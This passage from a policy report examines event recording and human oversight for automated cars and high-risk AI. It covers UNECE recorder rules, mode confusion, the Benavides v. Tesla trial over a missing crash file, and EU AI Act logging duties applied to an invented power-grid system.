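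The recording requirements began as a separate guidance document. UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* explains that the drafters moved them into an annex and added general requirements to the main text. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* calls for two kinds of data:

| Kind of data | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Time-stamped events | Switching a feature on or off; leaving the conditions for which the system was designed; fallback responses, such as bringing the car to a safe stop |
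| Continuous data around a trigger such as a collision | The vehicle's motion, and information from its sensors |

The requirements kept changing until the vote. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), an amendment proposed on 15 May, made visual images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger until 7 seconds after it. The working party adopted a revised version that month. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists further changes to the fallback and recording requirements in Regulation 185, so a manufacturer working from the April draft could easily build a recorder that doesn't meet the final requirements.

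The images fill the largest gap in the hypothetical record above. They show the road during the last seven seconds before the crash, so an investigator can judge whether the hazard was visible and what the driver faced on taking over. But the takeover demand in that example came nine seconds before the crash, so the images would begin too late to show what prompted it.

Events and sensor data together can also show whether the automation did its job. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, compares the storage system to an aircraft's black box and notes that a record of the fallback lets an investigator check whether the automation followed the correct procedure. This check is harder when a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. In an October 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation,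 Japan warned that limited insight into how such a model decides makes it difficult to find the root cause of an accident.

### When does a handover begin?

By October 2026, before Regulation 185 had taken effect, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council wanted to change it. They pointed out that the text doesn't clearly define when a deactivation started by the system begins, and proposed that an early notice telling the driver to prepare should not count as the start.

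The evidence depends on which warning a manufacturer counts as the start of a handover. If a car gives a gentle notice at 17:31:20 and an urgent demand at 17:31:40, and the driver takes over at 17:31:47, one manufacturer could log a handover of 27 seconds and another a handover of 7 seconds. The same driver would look slow in one record and quick in the other.

The same group proposed that the system reduce its control gradually as the driver takes over, and increase it again if the car becomes unstable. Judging by the jump in steering in the CD-player experiment, this should be safer than a sudden switch. But the driver and the system would both be steering for a short period during the handover, so the recorder would need to store each one's inputs and the weight given to them, as well as the time of deactivation.

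Their other proposals concern handovers that fail. If the driver isn't suitably engaged when the time runs out, the system would have to abandon the handover and bring the car to a safe state. If the driver had started the handover, the system could instead go back to what it was doing. In either case, it would promptly tell the driver that it had abandoned the handover and why. Without this message, a driver who had pressed the off switch might reasonably believe the system was off.

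Britain also raised the problem of how to record what happens after a car leaves its permitted conditions, and set out three possible ways to do it for one class of system. The departure itself is easy to log, but responsibility is likely to be most disputed in the period that follows.

### Why drivers mistake the mode

Even a perfect log of the driving mode would not show which mode the driver believed the car was in. The Dutch ministry of infrastructure is considering whether the approval of new vehicles should include a check on how they interact with drivers. Van der Ploeg and colleagues at TNO, which also produced the naval work on levels, develop a method for such a check and use mode confusion as their test case.

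They give three causes of mode confusion:

- The driver misreads what the car is doing. For example, the car slows on a hill, and the driver thinks that the cruise control has reacted to traffic.
- The driver has the wrong idea of what the system can do, such as believing that emergency braking recognises animals when it recognises only vehicles.
- The driver knows roughly how the system works but misjudges the danger, and looks away although the system can't handle merging traffic.

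Only the first of these is about the present moment. A better mode display could help with it, but would do little for a driver who reads the display correctly and misunderstands what it means, as the Asiana pilots did.

Earlier road studies reviewed by van der Ploeg and colleagues found that drivers in ordinary driving were confused about which mode the car was in. Mica Endsley kept notes on six months with a Tesla Model S, and this mode confusion was the most frequent problem. The lever for the cruise control and automatic steering was just below the one for the indicators, so the car sped up several times when Endsley meant to change lanes. In a 2018 study by Banks and colleagues, drivers often assumed the wrong mode even though they were alert and motivated. In a 2020 study by Wilson and colleagues, some participants believed that the car was steering when only the cruise control was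 on or when no automation was on. They often learned of their mistake from the researcher beside them or from the car's behaviour rather than from the display.

None of these mistakes led to a dangerous situation, perhaps partly because people who know they are in a study tend to pay attention.

Mode confusion is also hard to measure. Questionnaires depend on what people can report, and a slow reaction may come from tiredness or distraction rather than mode confusion. Eye tracking and heart rate can show strain but not its cause. Van der Ploeg and colleagues conclude that no single method is enough. After a crash, an investigator has even less evidence, because a recorder captures only the slow reaction.

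Their own method starts from SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), a safety standard for hazards that arise when everything is working as designed. An analyst looks for a weakness in the design and a condition that could trigger it. In one example, a driver tries to switch on hands-free steering but presses the neighboring button by mistake. The display gives no visible feedback, the driver lets go of the wheel, and the car drifts into the next lane. The trigger is the wrong button press, and the weakness is the missing feedback.

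The method uses the finished interface and documents that an approval authority can reasonably get, such as the owner's manual. The team first applied it on paper to a Mercedes-Benz EQS with a level 3 system, then revised it before the pilot tests. The method is practical because an authority doesn't have to wait for driver confusion to cause crashes.

Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe the scope of their study inconsistently. They say at one point that they treat mode confusion as the hazardous situation itself, and soon afterwards that they treat it as a condition that triggers one. The second seems right, since a driver who wrongly thinks that the steering is automatic is in danger only after letting go. Either way, the analysis doesn't go beyond mode confusion to estimate how likely a crash would be. An authority could use the analysis to find a misleading display, but would need other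 evidence to decide how serious the problem was.

### Benavides v. Tesla: was Autopilot driving?

In a fatal crash in Florida, the driver had overridden half of the automated system, and the manufacturer held the best record of what happened. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who had been standing with her beside the Tahoe.

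McGee settled with the victims' side. The claim against Tesla went to trial before a federal jury in Miami in July 2025.

Autopilot combined two functions, one that steered and one that controlled speed and the distance to traffic ahead. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the speed and distance control but not the steering.

| Task | Autopilot on, foot off the accelerator | Autopilot on, foot on the accelerator |
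|---|---|---|
| Steering | Car | Car |
| Speed, and slowing for obstacles | Car | Driver |
| Watching the road | Driver | Driver |

Tesla said McGee alone was at fault, because he was speeding and not looking at the road, and because pressing the accelerator had overridden Autopilot. It also said no car, in 2019 or since, would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was still engaged and that Tesla had let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. They also said Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and hadn't done enough to keep drivers attentive.

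Both descriptions of Autopilot's state were partly true. It was on for steering and overridden for speed, so a single log entry for "Autopilot" would have been misleading whether it was "on" or "overridden". The record needs one entry for each task, as in the table. Tesla had the stronger argument about braking, since the driver was in control of that task at the time. But a car that keeps steering may lead the driver to think it is still controlling everything else.

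McGee's testimony suggests that it did. He said he had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in front of it. This is the second cause given by van der Ploeg and colleagues, a wrong idea of what the system can do, and no data from the car could have shown that he had it.

Regulation 157 doesn't apply to driver assistance, which is what Autopilot was, but it would have treated the same action differently. If a driver presses the accelerator without holding the wheel, the system has to issue a takeover demand, and if the driver is holding the wheel, pressing the accelerator switches the system off. A system covered by the regulation couldn't have been on in the first place, because a road that ends in a T-junction doesn't meet its conditions.

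### The crash file that Tesla could not find

Press accounts of the trial describe a long dispute over the data. Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent a package of video and other data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. When the police and later the plaintiffs tried to obtain the data, Tesla said it didn't have it. The plaintiffs then hired a hacker who specializes in Tesla's computers, known online as greentheonly. He recovered data from a copy of the Autopilot unit's memory, along with evidence that the upload had taken place. Tesla later found the package on its own servers.

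Tesla's lawyers told the jury that the company had been clumsy but had not hidden anything. The plaintiffs saw it as concealment. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right, but the answer hardly matters for the design of a recorder. The record existed for years while the people who needed it were told that it did not, and they got it only because somebody could read a damaged computer without the manufacturer's help. Most families in their position would probably have given up or settled long before then.

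The plaintiffs used the recovered material to argue that the car had detected the obstacle ahead and failed to warn McGee in time. Tesla relied on the accelerator data. The two sides no longer disagreed much about what the car had done, but the jury still had to decide what it should have done and how much the driver's use of the accelerator excused Tesla.

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal and asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The judge reportedly refused in February 2026.

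Drivers are responsible throughout when they use assistance, and the jury evidently accepted that McGee was mainly to blame, but it still held the manufacturer liable for its part. A record of who held each task is therefore evidence about responsibility, but it doesn't settle how a court will divide the blame. Jurors don't publish their reasons, so nobody can say how much the missing file contributed to the punitive damages.

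### Who should hold the record?

Regulation 157's diagnostic port would have let the Florida police read the basic events from the car itself. The 2026 rules go further in some ways. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says the data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. The driver must also be able to see activations and deactivations on the vehicle's own display, although data protection rules may restrict access to the times.

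But the same provisions allow manufacturers to store the data *on or off* the vehicle. Off-board storage would survive a vehicle fire and can hold far more video, but it also recreates the arrangement in the Benavides case, where a company with a great deal to lose held the only complete copy. If a manufacturer says it has no data, a duty to make data readily available is of limited use to the person requesting it.

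As an inexpensive safeguard, the car could keep a record of every file it uploads, including the time, the size and a digital fingerprint of the contents. Investigators could then prove that a file existed, ask for it by name and check that nobody had altered it. The plaintiffs in Florida had to hire a hacker to get this information.

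## European rules for AI: duties to log events and to let people intervene

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events and to let people intervene. The UN rules for automated cars list the events that a car must record, but the AI Act covers systems as different as recruitment software and medical devices, so its duties are much more general. For nearly all high-risk systems, the Act does not specify what the log must contain.

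An AI system is high-risk if its use appears in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment and safety components in the electricity supply. It is also high-risk if it is a product that needs an independent safety check under existing EU law, as many medical devices do, or if it helps keep such a product safe. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

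| Article | Who has the duty | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build a system that can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

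The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the logs to serve three purposes: identifying situations that could create a risk or amount to a substantial modification of the system, helping the provider follow the system's performance after sale, and letting the deployer monitor its operation.

The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

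The Act requires that operators be able to override and stop a system. This is less than full adjustability, because an operator who can do both may still be unable to change the rule that divides the work between people and automation.

### When the duties begin

These four articles do not apply yet. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them without changing their wording.

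| System | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft, cars, trains and machinery | Not directly; the rules for each sector are to include similar requirements |

A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

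The sector rules may also omit some duties. New machinery rules must reflect Articles 12, 14 and 19, but the amendment doesn't mention Article 26, which requires deployers to keep logs. For medical devices, the Commission may limit some of the provider's duties where existing law protects people equally well, and it has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

### Is a power-grid assistant high-risk?

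Suppose a grid company buys an AI system that detects overloaded power lines and works out which districts to disconnect so that the rest of the network stays up. In Ask mode, the system proposes a disconnection and waits for an operator to approve it. In Act mode, it disconnects the district itself. A supervisor sets the load at which it may do so, currently 110% of the line's rating.

The system is high-risk if it is a safety component. Under the 2026 definition, a safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure would endanger them. A system that cuts off districts to protect the network seems to qualify on both grounds.

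The official examples are less clear. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* counts a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. But it excludes a system that detects such anomalies for a human operator to check, and one that warns the control centre of a coming outage, the latter partly because it does not act by itself.

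A provider probably could not avoid the duties by selling a version with only Ask mode, because an approval button does not change the system's role in keeping the grid safe. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) points out. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

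### What has to be in the grid log

Assume that the system is high-risk and that its provider first sells it in 2028, so all four articles apply.

| Event | Does the Act clearly require a record? |
|---|---|
| The system disconnects a district | Almost certainly, because this could put people at risk |
| Someone switches between Ask and Act | Not by name; the provider has to judge whether the change is relevant to risk or monitoring |
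| An operator rejects a proposal or reverses a disconnection | Not by name; Article 14 requires the ability to do this, not a record of it |
| An operator presses the stop button | Not by name, though a stop will often be a sign of risk |
| The supervisor changes the 110% threshold | Only if the change could create a risk or amount to a substantial modification |
| Who made each change, and why | No |

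A substantial modification is, roughly, a change that the provider did not plan for when it assessed the system and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. If the provider had allowed for settings between 100% and 120%, lowering the threshold to 105% would probably not count, but it would still matter a great deal to someone investigating a disconnection at 107%.

Article 12 lists what logs must record for systems that recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces, but it gives no such list for systems used in the grid. For recognition systems, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

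Here is an invented log from a provider that took a narrow view of its duty:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 02:14:05 | Line 7 at 114% of rating |
| 02:14:06 | Output: disconnect district D3; model version 4.2 |
| 02:14:31 | D3 disconnected |

If a patient in D3 dies when a ventilator loses power, investigators will want to know whether a person approved the disconnection. The 25-second gap could be the time an operator took to decide in Ask mode, or a built-in delay in Act mode. Investigators could tell which from the log if it also recorded the mode, the last mode change and who made it, the operator's response, and the threshold in force.

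The mode switch might be part of the control room's older software rather than the AI system. In that case, the AI may just receive permission to act, and the record of who gave that permission may be in another company's product. The duties to keep logs cover only logs that the AI system generates automatically, so the provider would have to make the system record every permission it receives.

### Are the logging duties specific enough?

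*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that current logging practice does not meet the logging duties. Logs usually cover inputs, outputs, times, software versions and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion about roles, delegation and oversight. The paper proposes a minimum record of the interaction between person and system, which the grid log above lacks.

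Phiri (2026) raised a similar problem in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, on a Commission discussion forum, asking whether organisations can show what oversight involved as well as that it took place. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* notes that many small firms point to an organisation chart as evidence. It suggests that better evidence would include a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the event that should make them intervene, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

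The Act's general wording is defensible, since no single list of events could suit both a power grid and a recruitment tool. It may also require more than it seems to. A deployer can hardly monitor a system with two modes if the log doesn't show which one it was in, so a log without the mode arguably fails Article 12's third purpose. I find this reading persuasive, but neither a provider nor the family of the patient in D3 can be sure that a regulator or court will agree.

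Providers and deployers must keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and for at least six months. The appropriate period may be much longer than the minimum. Six months would probably be enough to investigate a blackout, but not a cancer that appears 18 months after a clear screening result. A hospital that followed only the six-month minimum could by then have deleted the score and the rule in force at the time of the screening.

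### What the technical standards add

Standards are supposed to supply the details. Once the EU's Official Journal has listed a harmonised European standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging of events in AI systems | Final draft; European version planned for 14 June 2027 |
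| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Published in 2024 as a technical specification |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | European draft; check its stage before relying on it |

StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* now lists the logging standard as a final draft. Voting on an earlier draft closed on 11 February 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* from ISS, Serbia's standards body. The standard sets out common capabilities and requirements for logging, with a model for organising the information. It is meant for use with a risk management system, so which events are logged will probably still depend on how well the provider has analysed the risks. For example, a provider that never considered mode confusion might not log the mode.

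iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* gives the date for the European version. If the committee meets that date, grid suppliers will have less than six months before their duties begin.

The controllability specification applies more directly to dividing work between people and automation. It covers observing a system's state, moving between states, and transferring control, including what a transfer requires and what can go wrong during it. A designer who followed it for the grid would have to consider how an operator takes over from Act mode and how long that takes. But it is voluntary, and as an international technical specification it does not by itself give a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

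Much depends on these standards, so it matters who writes them and who can see the drafts. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for the standards organisations to work more openly.

### Does oversight expect too much of people?

IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a critic, Walter, who complains that too many people treat human oversight "as a panacea". According to HumanXAI (2026), Melanie Fink's analysis of Article 14 cites evidence that limited attention and over-reliance on automation make oversight much less effective.

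The Act partly anticipates this. Article 14 presents oversight as a way to address risks that remain after the other requirements have been applied, not as a replacement for them, and it explicitly mentions over-reliance. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The 2026 amendment weakened the general duty to train staff in AI but did not change this duty.

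These replies don't fully answer the objection. Knowing about over-reliance doesn't eliminate it, and training doesn't give operators more time to act. If the grid system disconnects a district within two seconds, the operator can only reverse it afterwards. A right to intervene also does little for operators who don't realise there is anything to stop, as Patriot's crews found.

If the system needs to disconnect one district and reroute power to another, pressing the stop button between the two steps could leave the grid worse off than finishing or never starting. The provider therefore has to work out what a safe state is at each step. For some steps, the safest response to the button may be to complete the sequence and then hand control to the operator, who needs to know this in advance.

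### How aviation grades the division of authority

The AI Act applies the same articles to Ask mode and Act mode, and requires only that oversight match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades an AI system by how authority is divided, which affects the objectives the designer must meet. The grades below follow EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, and the examples are invented.

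| Grade | Division of authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The AI gathers or analyses information | Software highlights a drone on a camera image |
| 1B | The AI supports a decision that the person makes | Software ranks airports for a diversion |
| 2A | The AI carries out tasks under a division fixed in advance, and the person keeps full authority | The pilot picks an airport and the AI programs the route |
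| 2B | Person and AI work towards a shared goal and can change who does what | The AI takes over the radio while the pilot deals with a fault |
| 3A | The AI decides and acts, and the person can override it | One person supervises many drones and responds to alerts |
| 3B | The AI decides and acts, and nobody can override it | An aircraft lands itself after its only pilot collapses |

The concept paper gives guidance only for levels 1 and 2. Level 2 adds objectives for how the person and the system work together, because the person must keep track of what the AI is doing as well as what it recommends. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed proposal for AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The final rules may differ from both documents.

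On this scale, the grid system's Ask mode would be about 2A. Act mode could be 2B or 3A, depending on whether the operator follows each disconnection or waits for an alert. The designer would have to decide which the operator will do before knowing which duties applied, whereas under Article 14 a designer could easily write only that "the operator supervises the system". Like other scales of automation, EASA's can hide differences between tasks.

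The AI Act applies to aviation only indirectly. When the Commission makes certain aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. These requirements include Articles 12 and 14 but not the log-keeping duties in Articles 19 and 26, so how long aviation systems' logs must be kept will depend on aviation rules.

### The burden on firms

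More than 110 European businesses, among others, lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The European Union granted a delay of 16 months for the uses in Annex III and one year for products. It accepted that late standards and slow national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and it also let smaller firms use simpler technical documentation.

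The complaint about timing was fair, since firms could not build to standards that did not exist, but it is a weaker argument against logging itself. A grid system might change mode a few times a day, and storing those changes with the operator's responses would cost almost nothing. The expensive parts are working out which events to log and training people to oversee the system. A vague duty probably raises the cost of working out which events to log, because every provider has to do it alone.

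### The privacy of the people in the log

A log that can show who approved a disconnection also records an operator's work. It could show how quickly the operator responds during a night shift and how often they disagree with the machine. If the system uses triggers like the brain-activity index for air traffic controllers, the log could also include measurements of the operator's body.

The Act leaves most of this to data protection law, which still applies in full to personal data in the logs and can change the six-month minimum. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers at work. This duty may not cover the grid operator, who uses the system but is not clearly "subject to" it in the Act's sense. An employer would still be wise to tell the operator.

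Restraint also helps safety, because operators who think that managers will count their overrides against them may stop overriding. A grid company could keep operators' names from its analysts, as airlines do with routine flight data. It could log a code for each operator and store the list of names separately, to be opened only after a serious incident. Investigators could still establish that a person, and not the system, had approved the disconnection of D3, and analysts could still see that operators were approving proposals too quickly.
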